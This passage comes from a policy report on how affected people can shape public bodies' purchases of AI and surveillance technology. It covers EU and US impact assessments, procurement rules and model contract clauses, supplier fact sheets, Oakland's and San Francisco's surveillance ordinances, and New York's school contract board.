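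People who suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act's main list of fines covers the other duties of organisations that use high-risk systems but omits Article 27, so penalties for breaching that article depend more on national law.

Article 27 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Etemad reports that in June 2026 the EU deferred the Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027. These include Article 27 and the employer's duty under Article 26 to inform workers. A public body that buys a system now therefore has more than a year before it should have to complete a fundamental rights assessment.

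### Federal agencies in the United States

The White House budget office sets the rules for AI in US federal agencies. Its memo of March 2024, M-24-10, and the April 2025 memo that replaced it, M-25-21, both require an impact assessment. They differ mainly in what agencies owe the people affected:

| Duty | March 2024, for AI that affects rights | April 2025, for "high-impact" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and testing before use | Yes | Yes |
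| Consultation | Affected communities, and the public where appropriate | End users and the public, where appropriate |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Yes | No separate duty |
| Letting people opt out in favour of a human | Where practicable | No |
| A way to appeal | Yes | Yes |

An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The 2025 assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, data quality, possible effects on people, costs and the results of an independent review. An official must also accept the remaining risk. Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements.

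The change from "affected communities" to "end users" matters because the two can be different people. The end user of a benefits system may be the caseworker who reads its scores. The 2024 memo also barred agencies from using a system if they concluded from the feedback that it would do more harm than good. The agency still made that judgement, so the communities had no veto, but objectors could at least point to a rule linking their views to a decision not to proceed.

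Private companies have no general federal duty of this kind. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025 would require developers to "meaningfully consult" stakeholders, but members of Congress have introduced versions of the bill since 2019 and none has become law.

### Designs that give people a larger part

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, published model rules in 2022 for public authorities that use algorithms to make decisions. For high-risk systems, the rules add public participation and review by an independent expert board. The independent board would fix one weakness of the Canadian system, in which the department chooses its own reviewers. However, the rules are not binding unless a legislature adopts them.

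In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report for the Spanish consumer federation CECU, Russo Botero and Scott (2025) argue that organisations should go beyond the text of Article 27 by including affected groups and outside experts in the assessment, answering their concerns and explaining the final decision. They also argue that there should always be an option to halt or refuse a deployment that crosses a red line or infringes rights without good justification, and that people should be able to challenge the result afterwards.

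This comes closer to a binding say, but much would depend on who decides that a system has crossed a red line. If the buyer decides, the option to refuse adds little, because buyers can already choose not to proceed. If a regulator decides, affected groups would have someone to appeal to, but they would still have to persuade the regulator. Russo Botero and Scott also accept that participation needs money, which Article 27 doesn't provide.

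The most practical design is the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), which Data & Society, an American research institute, wrote with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that work on AI governance. It draws on 18 months of pilots and is meant for city staff without a large technical team. Staff first identify community organisations whose members the system would affect. They then hold two sessions with each group, a 90-minute introduction to AI and a discussion of the proposed system lasting a little over an hour. Staff analyse what people said and write a report, which the toolkit recommends publishing and sharing with the participants.

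The toolkit deals with obstacles to participation that formal regimes ignore. Its checklist includes interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for the community organisations. The timing is also better, because Data & Society advise staff to start when they are defining the problem or asking suppliers what is available, before the city has chosen a product.

Participants don't vote, and the city can go ahead over their objections. They are paid for their time but get no money to hire their own expert, and the city or its partners provide the introduction to AI. Residents would therefore have to judge the system largely on what its prospective buyer told them. The toolkit works best for an agency that would listen anyway, and even then two meetings have to represent a group that may number thousands.

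### Paperwork, or evidence for opponents?

Critics say impact assessments reduce political disputes to paperwork. Russo Botero and Scott warn of a "tick box culture" in which organisations complete a template to comply with the law instead of protecting people's rights. Canada's scoring partly supports this criticism because a department can reduce its obligations by answering mitigation questions well, without changing what its system decides.

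The Canadian government published its AI Register in November 2025, drawing partly on information in its impact assessments. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register and found that 86 percent were for internal use. The entries described the technology but said little about how staff used their discretion, what training they had or how uncertain the outputs were. Das and colleagues conclude that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". They did not study people who had tried to use the register, so their findings don't show how much a determined opponent could do with the information it contains.

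Defenders can reply that a published assessment gives courts, journalists and campaigners something to work with. The employment insurance form, for example, shows that the department consulted nobody outside government, did not analyse the data by gender, and thought losing $300 was a negligible harm. Without the form, a journalist would have needed a records request to discover this, and the department might have refused it. The current form should reveal more, because officials must name the groups likely to suffer most from the system and say whether they consulted them.

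RisCanvi, a system without a published impact assessment, gives this reply some support. The Catalan prison system has used the algorithm since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and it influences decisions on parole and temporary release. According to Russo Botero and Scott, the authorities did not tell prisoners how the risk assessments worked, and journalists and outside auditors needed years to uncover details. An early public impact assessment could have saved much of that work, but it might not have changed the outcome, since the authorities kept using RisCanvi after outsiders had found that it tended to overestimate risk.

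A court has been more effective than impact assessments. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, after civil society groups sued. It held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the public could not check how the system worked. The groups won without a published assessment because they had a right that a judge could enforce, and the government's secrecy helped their case. An assessment could have given them better evidence, but it could also have helped the government show that it had considered the risks.

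Cases in which an assessment stopped a purchase are hard to find, and publication rules make them harder to detect. A Canadian department must complete one assessment at the start of the design phase and another before launch, but it only has to publish the final one. If the first assessment persuaded officials to abandon a project, the public might never know. Assessments may therefore prevent more bad systems than the record shows, but there is no evidence of how many. In Smart Check, the best-documented European case of a city abandoning such a system, a test on live applications led to the decision.

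Assessments are likely to be most useful to people who already have some other power. If a Canadian federal department answers on the form that a project will have major effects on staff, a federal union can raise this in bargaining. A claimant with a lawyer can cite the department's answers in an appeal. People with neither a union nor a lawyer have to rely on someone else to read the form.

Earlier publication would probably help affected people more than additional questions. Canadian departments already have to complete an assessment at the design stage, so publishing it then would take little extra work. Opponents would see the department's reasons while it could still choose another supplier or drop the idea. Officials might write a more cautious first draft if they knew the public would read it, but a cautious document before the purchase is more useful to objectors than a frank one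 afterwards.

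## What can public procurement rules guarantee?

Procurement law guarantees suppliers a fair contest for public money, but it guarantees almost nothing to the people a purchase affects. The law allows public buyers to give those people a part in deciding whether to buy, seats on the panel that scores the bids, and a vote on renewal. Buyers rarely do this, and many AI purchases never go through a tender.

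The legal limits described here come from the EU's 2014 procurement directive, which covers larger purchases by public bodies. American states and cities write their own rules, but their procurement stages are similar.

### What a buyer could offer at each stage

Suppose a city in the EU wants software to rank applications for social housing. Until it publishes a tender, the EU procurement directive hardly restricts whom it consults, as long as no supplier gains an unfair advantage. The city could promise not to publish a tender unless a panel of housing applicants agreed. Suppliers would have little ground to complain, since a public body has no duty to buy.

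The directive gives one group, disabled people, a guarantee at this stage. Specifications for products that people will use themselves must normally take account of disabled users. This helps a blind applicant who has to fill in an online form, but not one whom the software ranks unfairly.

The directive doesn't prescribe who sits on an ordinary evaluation panel, so the city could let applicants score the bids, but current practice is different. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. In the one evaluation they describe closely, ten city employees marked each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then chose three suppliers for a live demonstration.

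Applicants on a panel would have to declare any interest in a bidder, judge every bid by the same published criteria and keep suppliers' trade secrets. They could not tell other applicants about the confidential parts of a bid, so they would find it hard to consult the people they represented.

The criteria must also be linked to what the city is buying. The city could reward software that explains its rankings clearly, but not a supplier's gifts to local charities. Criteria can still reward benefits to people who never use the product. In *Concordia Bus* (2002), the EU Court of Justice let Helsinki give extra points for quieter buses with lower emissions, which benefit people along the route. But a criterion such as "acceptable to the community" would probably fail, because bidders could not know what it meant and the city could not check whether they met it.

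Points alone give applicants less power than they may seem to. Suppose two invented bidders receive these scores:

| Criterion | Maximum | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 50 | 38 |
| Technical quality | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Clear explanations and easy correction of errors, scored by applicants | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 77 |

Bidder A wins, although the applicants gave it only 4 points out of 20. If the tender had set a minimum of 10 on their criterion, the city would have had to reject A. The Court accepted minimum quality scores in *Montte* (2018), and it has held that a buyer who opens a tender need not award a contract. If every bid fell short of the minimum, the city could end the tender without buying anything. This would give the applicants something close to a veto, but they would have to base their scores on the published criterion. If they marked every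 bid down because they opposed ranking software in principle, a losing supplier could challenge the result.

The city could use the contract to ban particular uses, such as selling applicants' data or using the rankings in eviction cases. The city can enforce the first ban against the supplier. The second restricts the city itself, and a supplier has little reason to sue its own customer. The contract could therefore let applicants enforce the second ban. In England, a 1999 law allows a contract to give a named outsider that right. A similar clause could let the applicants' panel end the contract if an audit found more errors than an agreed limit. Suppliers would charge for the extra risk, and the city would have to include the clause in the tender documents, because a substantial change after signing can require a new tender.

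A vote at renewal raises fewer legal problems, since the supplier normally has no right to an optional extension, but affected groups may have to wait years for it. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, report an average length of seven years across more than 600 American state AI contracts. If a new tender took 18 months, as the one for the NHS platform should, the vote would have to take place about five and a half years into a seven-year contract for a replacement to be ready on time.

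Affected people might also struggle to enforce any of these promises. EU law requires member states to let suppliers with an interest in a contract challenge the tender, but it doesn't require them to give residents the same right. Many countries restrict how far a public body may hand its decisions to outsiders, so an agreement not to buy without the applicants' consent might need legislation to authorize it.

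### Model clauses bind the supplier

Several organisations have written contract terms that public buyers can copy. The most detailed is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not represent the Commission's official position. The clauses originated in terms that Amsterdam drew up in 2018, according to *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023). Public bodies do not have to use the clauses, but a supplier who signs a contract that includes them must comply with them.

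Before delivery, the supplier must assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system, and give staff a way to override or stop it. The supplier must keep logs and may use the buyer's data only to carry out the contract, unless an annex allows more. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year, and again after any substantial modification, and can publish the conclusions. A supplier that doesn't fix defects by the buyer's deadline is in default.

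These powers are useful, but they belong to the buyer, so the housing applicants could not demand an audit. The buyer pays the auditor and normally pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs too, unless the audit finds a breach. This gives a city with a tight budget a reason not to order one. The supplier also judges whether the risk that remains after its precautions is acceptable.

The terms that would help affected people most are optional. One requires the supplier to help the buyer explain to people how the system contributed to a decision about them. The September 2023 draft had not marked this duty as optional. Another requires the supplier to cooperate with a fundamental rights impact assessment. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the 2025 update "really minor" and says its commentary does little to explain how the clauses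 fit into the rest of a contract. This is a serious gap for buyers without specialist lawyers.

American cities have a shorter template from the GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes a Vendor Agreement with ten provisions on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight and audits. This agreement, too, binds the supplier once a buyer attaches it to a contract. Most of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study planned to pick the parts that mattered most to them. The City of Everett, in Washington State, has a similar term in its agreement with the software supplier Govstream, which gives the city the right to audit relevant work, services and documents.

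*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes clauses for city systems that score streets or generate planning images. They cover disclosure, audit access, data use, and when a system must be recommissioned or retired. A companion paper, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), adds standing panels of residents that could recommend pausing or revising a system. Unlike an advisory group for a single tender, the panels would continue after the purchase. But they could only make recommendations, so their influence would depend on whether someone at the city had to act on them.

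Few contracts contain terms of this kind. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Of these provisions, 77 percent were boilerplate, 5.3 percent concerned transparency and 2.4 percent concerned fairness and accountability. The 2.4 percent amounts to about 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts had none.

The contract terms that Kim and Kesari class as boilerplate may matter more than the name suggests, because they include indemnification, which sets who pays if someone sues. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, a procurement specialist negotiated over whether the supplier would pay if residents sued the city for bias. Such a term gives the supplier a financial reason to avoid discrimination, even though it doesn't mention fairness.

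Still, a missing audit clause can do harm. Michigan signed a $47 million contract in 2013 for MiDAS, a system that ran unemployment benefits and looked for fraud. By 2015 it had wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. According to Kim and Kesari, that contract had no meaningful provisions on transparency, bias testing or independent audits, and Michigan didn't add any to the ten-year, $78 million contract for the system's replacement.

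### What suppliers disclose

The GovAI Coalition also publishes an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about an AI product, including its training data, performance and biases. According to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page, the idea came from a problem in San José, where suppliers were reluctant to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use. Completing the form is voluntary unless a buyer requires it. The coalition keeps the answers in a registry and may publish them, so residents could read about a product before their city chose it.

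For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the FactSheet answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group.

| What the FactSheets disclosed | Number, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Top score for describing the product's use and limits | 16 |
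| Lowest score for describing the training data | 22 |
| No performance results at all | 21 |

Of the 21 without results, 18 named a way of measuring performance but gave no figures. One supplier reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing", and another claimed that its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. A manager may care about the time saved, but the people described in the reports can't use that figure to judge whether the reports are accurate. None of the tests used publicly available data, so outsiders couldn't repeat them.

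The researchers worked with the coalition and volunteered in it, so they had no obvious reason to judge its form harshly. They attribute the vague answers mainly to suppliers' incentives. Suppliers saw the form partly as advertising and feared that competitors would get their answers under public records laws. Many also build their products on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on.

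A supplier may tell a buyer more in confidence, but then residents can't see the answers. Secrecy can also continue after the purchase. Kim and Kesari cite an Idaho agency that refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, claiming it was a supplier's trade secret. A buyer can avoid part of the problem by setting its own test and publishing the results, which show how a product behaves without revealing how it works.

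Kim and Kesari want states to make a completed fact sheet a condition of every award and renewal. Their other rule, "no test, no renewal", would probably achieve more. The coalition's own review mostly checks whether a form is complete, and a supplier can complete one without disclosing much. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise the coalition not to certify products on the FactSheet alone, and recommend using the form to start a conversation with the supplier.

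### Principles for participation, and a Welsh duty

While model clauses and fact sheets govern what suppliers owe buyers, the *Principles for Public Participation in the Procurement of AI* cover what buyers owe the public. ParticipationAI, a team based in Spain, wrote the principles with the British campaign group Connected by Data and planned to launch them at the Open Government Partnership summit in October 2025 (Davies 2025, *Washington Workshop*).

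The first of the ten principles is that a buyer should define the problem together with the public and not assume that AI is the solution. If a supplier proposed the idea, the buyer should check that the problem is a priority and discuss alternatives with stakeholders. Other principles call for participation at every stage, training that doesn't come from suppliers, and a budget for public engagement. Each principle has standards for buyers to check themselves against, such as whether they can show how public input made a difference.

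The principles cover the right moments, but they are voluntary and give affected groups no procedure for stopping a purchase. A buyer could meet the standard on public input by changing one feature, as Amsterdam did when it dropped age from Smart Check and carried on. Their main use may be political, because residents can hold a council to a standard it has publicly adopted.

Welsh law goes further for workers. The Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023 requires many public bodies to seek consensus or compromise with their unions when they set well-being objectives and take strategic decisions on how to meet them. Connected by Data's *Worker voice in public sector procurement of digital and AI systems*, a toolkit written with the Welsh trade union federation, applies the Act to technology purchases. According to guidance from the Workforce Partnership Council, where the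 Welsh government, public employers and unions meet, the Social Partnership Council can receive reports of public bodies that fail in their duty. Public bodies must seek agreement but needn't reach it, so the duty resembles American bargaining more than German co-determination. It also gives no role to people who use the services.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | If the buyer ignores affected people |
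|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | The supplier, once they are in a contract | The clauses give them no remedy |
| GovAI Vendor Agreement | The supplier, once it is in a contract | It mainly protects the buyer |
| GovAI FactSheet | Nobody, unless a buyer requires it | They can use the answers, if public, in a campaign |
| Participation principles | Nobody | They can criticise a buyer that adopted the principles |
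| Welsh social partnership duty | Public bodies that the Act covers | The Social Partnership Council can receive a report, but only the workforce has a say |

### Purchases that never reach a tender

Every power described so far depends on someone defining a need, comparing offers and signing a contract. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often skip some of these steps when they acquire AI, and sometimes skip all of them.

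Small purchases can fall outside procurement controls. City staff can buy cheap software with an official payment card, and several cities didn't review these purchases centrally. An IT director in a large city said there was little control over, or even knowledge of, what departments bought below a certain value. The EU directive also applies only above a threshold, which is a little over €200,000 for most local authorities' service contracts, although national rules may cover smaller ones.

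Free tools and pilots can go ahead without even a budget decision. One city ran a trial of generative AI for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its supplier. Price is a poor guide to risk in such cases. Palantir gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift, and it affected residents who appeared in police data as much as if the city had paid for it.

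Under a shared contract, one public body runs the tender and negotiates with the supplier, and others then buy on the same terms. Kim and Kesari report that NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing programme run by American states' procurement officials, handled more than four in five of the state AI contracts in their collection. In that programme, one lead state negotiates and dozens of others can adopt the result. Strong and weak clauses on bias testing would both spread this way, so campaigners have good reason to concentrate on the lead state, but people who live elsewhere usually have no standing there.

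AI added through updates may be the hardest to catch, since the city already owns the software. Employees in Johnson and colleagues' study described suppliers that added AI features under existing contracts and wouldn't let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others couldn't easily drop software that the whole organisation relied on. The EU model clauses cover new versions of an AI system, but they are unlikely to be in a contract for software that had no AI when the buyer signed. The State Bar of California uses its *Vendor AI FactSheet* (2026) to ask suppliers whether their product includes AI and whether they use AI in their own operations to process the Bar's data.

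Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews with city employees, not a count of purchases, that cities most often acquire AI outside a formal tender. They recruited interviewees through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. The interviews ended in June 2024, so they may understate how much AI now arrives through updates. Counting purchases might also overstate the problem for affected people, because a system that decides benefits for a whole state costs far more than a purchasing card limit allows. Even so, cities also get AI through gifts and updates, so rules tied to a tender will miss some systems that matter.

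Three of the seven cities had responded with an AI review separate from procurement, which could also cover free and low-cost tools. A separate process would also suit a binding say for affected groups. German works councils already have a right over monitoring tools, however the employer obtained them. A right for residents would cover more cases if a new use of AI triggered it, whether or not the city had run a tender.

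### Buying power and its cost

Supporters of procurement reform argue, with some justification, that governments are large customers and can demand better products without waiting for new laws. Kim and Kesari note that the same suppliers sell to many states, so a term a supplier accepts in one state is easier to ask for in the next. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, where policy made AI reviews mandatory, an IT director refused a purchase after the supplier said that information about its model's performance was proprietary.

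That director had the authority to refuse. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. Suppliers often rejected requests for basic information, including accuracy figures for different demographic groups. A single city is rarely important enough to change a supplier's mind, and a supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to provide the information. A national government that buys directly from a frontier developer may have more leverage.

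Demands on suppliers also take up the buyer's time and money. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* guide warns that unrealistic expectations about matters such as accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. Buyers also need people who can interpret suppliers' answers. A privacy specialist in a large city told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked suppliers for performance statistics but didn't know which values were good enough. Staff in smaller cities were less likely to know that resources such as the FactSheet existed. After one city installed gunshot detection software, the supplier provided neither an evaluation nor advice on how to do one, so the staff had to devise their own measures.

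Kim and Kesari reply that good review can be cheap. San José's privacy office, which has no budget line of its own, approves low-risk requests quickly and keeps full assessments for high-risk ones. But San José has about a million residents and specialist staff. A town with one IT manager could copy the city's forms but would lack its expertise, and it could make little use of an audit right if it couldn't afford an auditor.

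Pooling is the most realistic option for small authorities. By 2026 the GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies, who could share test results as well as templates. But pooling moves decisions further from the people they affect. Under the coalition's 2024 rules, civil society groups could attend general meetings, but only government agencies could vote or sit on the board. Residents can attend their own town council's meetings, but they have no comparable way to question a lead state's negotiators. The lead state would need to include them before signing a shared contract on their behalf.

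## What happens when a public body must vote before the purchase?

Some American cities and school systems can't sign certain technology contracts until a council or board approves them at a public meeting. If the vote fails, officials must win another before going ahead. Opponents of a purchase therefore have a binding decision they can try to influence, which procurement rules and impact assessments seldom give them. But the people the technology affects rarely cast the deciding votes. Under local surveillance ordinances they can usually only advise the council. On the board that approves contracts for New York City's public schools, members chosen by parent councils hold 5 of the 24 votes.

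### How a surveillance ordinance works

Surveillance ordinances respond to purchases that the public learned about late or not at all. In Detroit, the police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or a council vote, according to Pandey and Saxena. In Oakland, California, city staff spent five years planning a citywide surveillance system in secret. The council cut the project back sharply after a public outcry. The city then set up a volunteer Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 and passed its surveillance ordinance in 2018.

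Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, adopted the first such ordinance in June 2016. By January 2022 there were 22, seven of them in California, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet that urged Portland, Oregon, to pass one too. Pandey and Saxena cite a higher number, 25 by 2021, probably because it includes weaker laws. Both numbers are tiny next to the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies.

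Oakland's law is one of the strongest. As revised by the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* in January 2021, it sets out these steps:

1. **Early notice.** Before staff apply for a grant or invite proposals for a new technology, they must tell the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, who puts the plan on the agenda of its next meeting.
2. **Impact report.** Staff publish a report on how the technology works, where they would use it, what it costs, what went wrong elsewhere and how it might discriminate. They also have to list the alternatives they considered and explain why each is inadequate.
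3. **Use policy.** Staff draft enforceable rules on who may use the technology and for what, how long the city keeps the data, and who else can see it.
4. **Commission review.** The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it takes more than 90 days, staff can go to the council without a recommendation.
5. **Council vote.** The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal safeguards civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
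6. **Annual report.** Staff report each year on how they used the technology, whom they shared data with, what complaints they received and whether it worked. The council then looks again at its original finding. If it withdraws that finding, the city must stop using the technology.
7. **Right to sue.** Anyone can ask a court to enforce the ordinance. People whom the city monitored unlawfully can claim at least $1,000, or $100 for each day of the breach if that comes to more, and the city pays the legal costs of those who win.

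The right to sue mostly protects the procedure. A resident could sue if the police skipped the impact report, but would find it much harder to overturn a vote on the grounds that the council had weighed the benefits badly.

Oakland's staff need council approval to buy surveillance equipment, accept it as a gift or otherwise acquire it without paying. They also need approval to share data with another agency or to use an approved technology for a new purpose or in a new place. Oakland's law would therefore have covered the predictive policing software that Palantir gave to New Orleans. It also bans predictive policing and facial recognition outright, so staff can't propose them unless the council changes the law.

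The city must publish its surveillance contracts as far as the law allows. The ordinance voids any confidentiality agreement that conflicts with it, so a supplier cannot rely on such an agreement to keep its product secret.

### Oakland's licence-plate cameras

In 2025 the Oakland police asked for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras photograph passing vehicles and use software to read their licence plates. The contract would cover 290 licence plate cameras and 40 new ones that operators can turn and zoom. The police would also connect privately owned security cameras to the network. Opponents feared that federal agencies would get the data and use it to find immigrants, or people who had come to California for reproductive or gender-affirming care.

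The Privacy Advisory Commission voted 4 to 2 against the proposal in October. In November the council's Public Safety Committee split 2 to 2. Many people expected the proposal to return to that committee with amendments, Piedmont Exedra reports, but another committee sent it straight to the full council. On December 16, after hearing from 145 members of the public, the council approved it 7 to 1.

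Council members Charlene Wang, who had supported the contract in committee, and Rowena Brown, who had opposed it, had meanwhile added conditions. Their amendments tightened the limits on sharing data with agencies outside California and required five independent audits during the two years. Brown then voted in favour.

The amendments addressed the privacy objection without reducing the number of cameras. It is hard to tell how much the commission influenced them. Brown and Wang might have asked for the same limits even without the commission, after listening to critics at the hearings, but the commission had put the objection on record two months earlier.

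Oakland's ordinance allowed the council to do all this because the council only has to consider the commission's recommendation. Requiring a two-thirds majority to override the commission might not have changed the outcome, since the proposal would have needed six of the council's eight votes and it got seven.

People with similar backgrounds also disagreed about the cameras. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant, told the council that they protected immigrant businesses from crime in a city with 509 police officers, though a study had recommended 877. Another resident, Alberto Parra, said people in a sanctuary city, one that limits its cooperation with federal immigration enforcement, should not be afraid to drive to work or church. Both could reasonably say the decision affected them. The council heard both, but the commission's vote could count only as one side of the argument.

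The police said that data from licence-plate cameras had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 29 guns since July 2024. An officer also credited the cameras with deterring homicides and carjackings, both of which had fallen. The arrests are better evidence of the cameras' value than the fall in crime is, since that could have had many causes. The annual reports required by the ordinance should help, because they must include crime statistics that allow residents to judge whether a technology works.

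Other cities in the region turned against Flock after using it. Richmond and Santa Cruz shut off their cameras in the month before Oakland's vote because of concerns about privacy breaches. Mountain View officials voted to end their contract after an audit found that federal agencies had been able to see local camera data without the police department's knowledge, according to a photo caption in Local News Matters. Mountain View therefore had a specific failure to act on, whereas Oakland's commission had to argue mostly from what had happened in other places. If one of Oakland's five audits finds something similar, the council will have to take it into account when it reviews the cameras.

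### Why councils rarely refuse

Refusals have been rare under these ordinances. According to the fact sheet, councils and county boards in the seven California jurisdictions had permanently rejected one proposal by January 2022. They had sent several others back for more work, but none had ordered staff to stop using a technology already in use.

The fact sheet also allows a rough estimate of how many proposals they approved. Santa Clara County had introduced policies for more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions averaged about 10 policies each, which makes about 190 in total. One rejection out of 190 is around half a percent.

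This has two main explanations. Staff who know they must publish an impact report may drop or improve a weak proposal before the vote. Michael Ford, who managed parking programmes in Oakland, said the process made his team deal with problems it might have overlooked, and that its proposals then passed unanimously. Councils may also defer to their departments. The police chief in Davis, another of the seven, said his council had approved most of what he asked for and that the "real goal" had been to disclose what the police had.

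Both explanations are probably partly true. There is little record of proposals that staff abandon before they reach the commission. Comparing what similar cities with and without an ordinance buy would give better evidence.

The fact sheet's figures come from supporters of the ordinances, who had an interest in reassuring officials in Portland. They presented the lack of refusals as a sign that the model is practical, which may be good politics but is an odd way to recommend a law meant to let the public refuse.

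Oakland's council and commission had usually agreed until then. The city's chief privacy officer, Joe DeVries, said in the fact sheet that the council had "easily and unanimously approved each recommendation" the commission made. This could mean the council respected the commission, or that the commission had rarely asked for anything difficult. The Flock vote suggests the commission's influence is weaker when the police strongly want something and many residents agree.

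### Backlogs, exemptions and emergencies

San Francisco's June 2019 ordinance shows how a department can avoid a vote and keep using a technology. Departments had to list the surveillance tools they already used and propose a policy for each by December 2019. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) reported that 31 of those tools still had no approved policy more than six years after the law passed. The police owned 22 of them, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

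The law lets departments keep using an older tool until the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, approves or rejects a policy for it. A department that never submits a policy can therefore use the tool indefinitely. Under Oakland's law, by contrast, if the commission misses its 90-day deadline on an existing technology and the council then goes four meetings without approving it, the city must stop using it until the council does.

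San Francisco's delays have causes other than reluctance. The city gave the committee that administers the ordinance no extra money, and the committee assigned one full-time employee to it. The same procedure applied to a device that anonymously counts park visitors and to a drone that can recognise faces. By August 2024 the city had approved policies for 53 technologies, so the process worked, though slowly. In 2022 the fact sheet had reported no evidence of an undue burden, partly because no department in Santa Clara had formally asked for relief or more staff. The auditors' findings are a better guide to the burden, since a department can fall behind without asking for relief.

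The auditors recommended that San Francisco consider a system like San José's, which sends only high-risk uses to the council. This would save time but also let officials decide which proposals are risky enough for a vote. San José had four full-time employees and one part-time employee to make those judgements. In a city with fewer reviewers, a department might call its own project low-risk and go unchallenged.

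Some agencies don't need approval. San Francisco's district attorney and sheriff are exempt if they certify in a letter that complying would obstruct their investigations or prosecutions, and together they have 48 exempt technologies. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which exempted body-worn cameras, public cameras run by the police, and drones used in vehicle pursuits, including drones with facial recognition. The police can also try a new technology for a year without a policy, then keep using it until the board decides.

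Proposition E was a binding public vote, and it weakened the protection for people the police watch. The vote was citywide, and most residents have little reason to expect the police to track them. A majority vote protects an affected group only if the group is large or enough other people sympathise with it.

Emergencies are another way around the vote:

| City | What counts as an emergency | What the police must do |
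|---|---|---|
| Oakland | A good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, or that evidence of it is at risk. Some events with 10,000 or more people also qualify | Return the equipment within seven days, unless the council extends this or approves the technology, and report to the commission |
| San Francisco | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Stop within seven days and report to the board within 60 |
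| Detroit | Whatever the police decide it means, according to Pandey and Saxena | Get the council's approval in closed session |

Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police use any new surveillance technology. It followed years of protest against the facial recognition contract the police had signed in 2017. Tawana Petty, who had helped organise the protests, objected that the emergency clause would allow "repeat extensions" and called this a "predictable slippery slope". Pandey and Saxena don't describe a case in which the police used the clause this way. But the clause lets the police define an emergency and keeps the discussion private, which makes misuse hard to detect.

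An ordinance in 2017 requiring a vote before purchase would have forced Detroit to debate facial recognition earlier, but it might well have produced the same contract. In September 2020, the city council heard residents' objections and still voted to renew the contract. One member, James Tate, said that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool.

In San Francisco, where the rules are tighter, the problem has been enforcement. The auditors found six emergency reports, all from the police, and two were late, by 8 and 45 days. No city office has the job of checking whether departments report every emergency. Residents can sue, but they must first complain in writing and give the city 30 days to correct the problem, and they can't complain about a use they don't know about.

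Lawsuits have been rare. The fact sheet reports three in the seven California jurisdictions between June 2016 and January 2022. One dispute was over documents that Oakland's commission could not get from the police. The right to sue let the campaign group Secure Justice pursue them, but the group needed lawyers and time to obtain what the commission should have received routinely.

### Who votes on New York's school contracts

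The Panel for Educational Policy, New York City's school board, votes on the Education Department's major contracts, as well as on school closures and policy. It has 24 voting members. The Panel for Educational Policy's *Governance Bylaws* (2025) and state law divide the seats as follows:

| Seats | Who chooses the members | Parents of public school students |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The mayor | At least four |
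| 5 | The presidents of the city's five boroughs, one each | All |
| 5 | The presidents of Community Education Councils, which represent parents locally, choosing one from each borough | All |
| 1 (the chair) | The mayor, from a list supplied by state lawmakers | Not required |

At least 14 of the 24 must therefore be parents, counting those whose children left the schools within the past two years. But the mayor chooses more members than anyone else, and only five members are accountable to other parents, through the presidents of the parent councils. Two high school students can speak but not vote, and teachers have no reserved seat.

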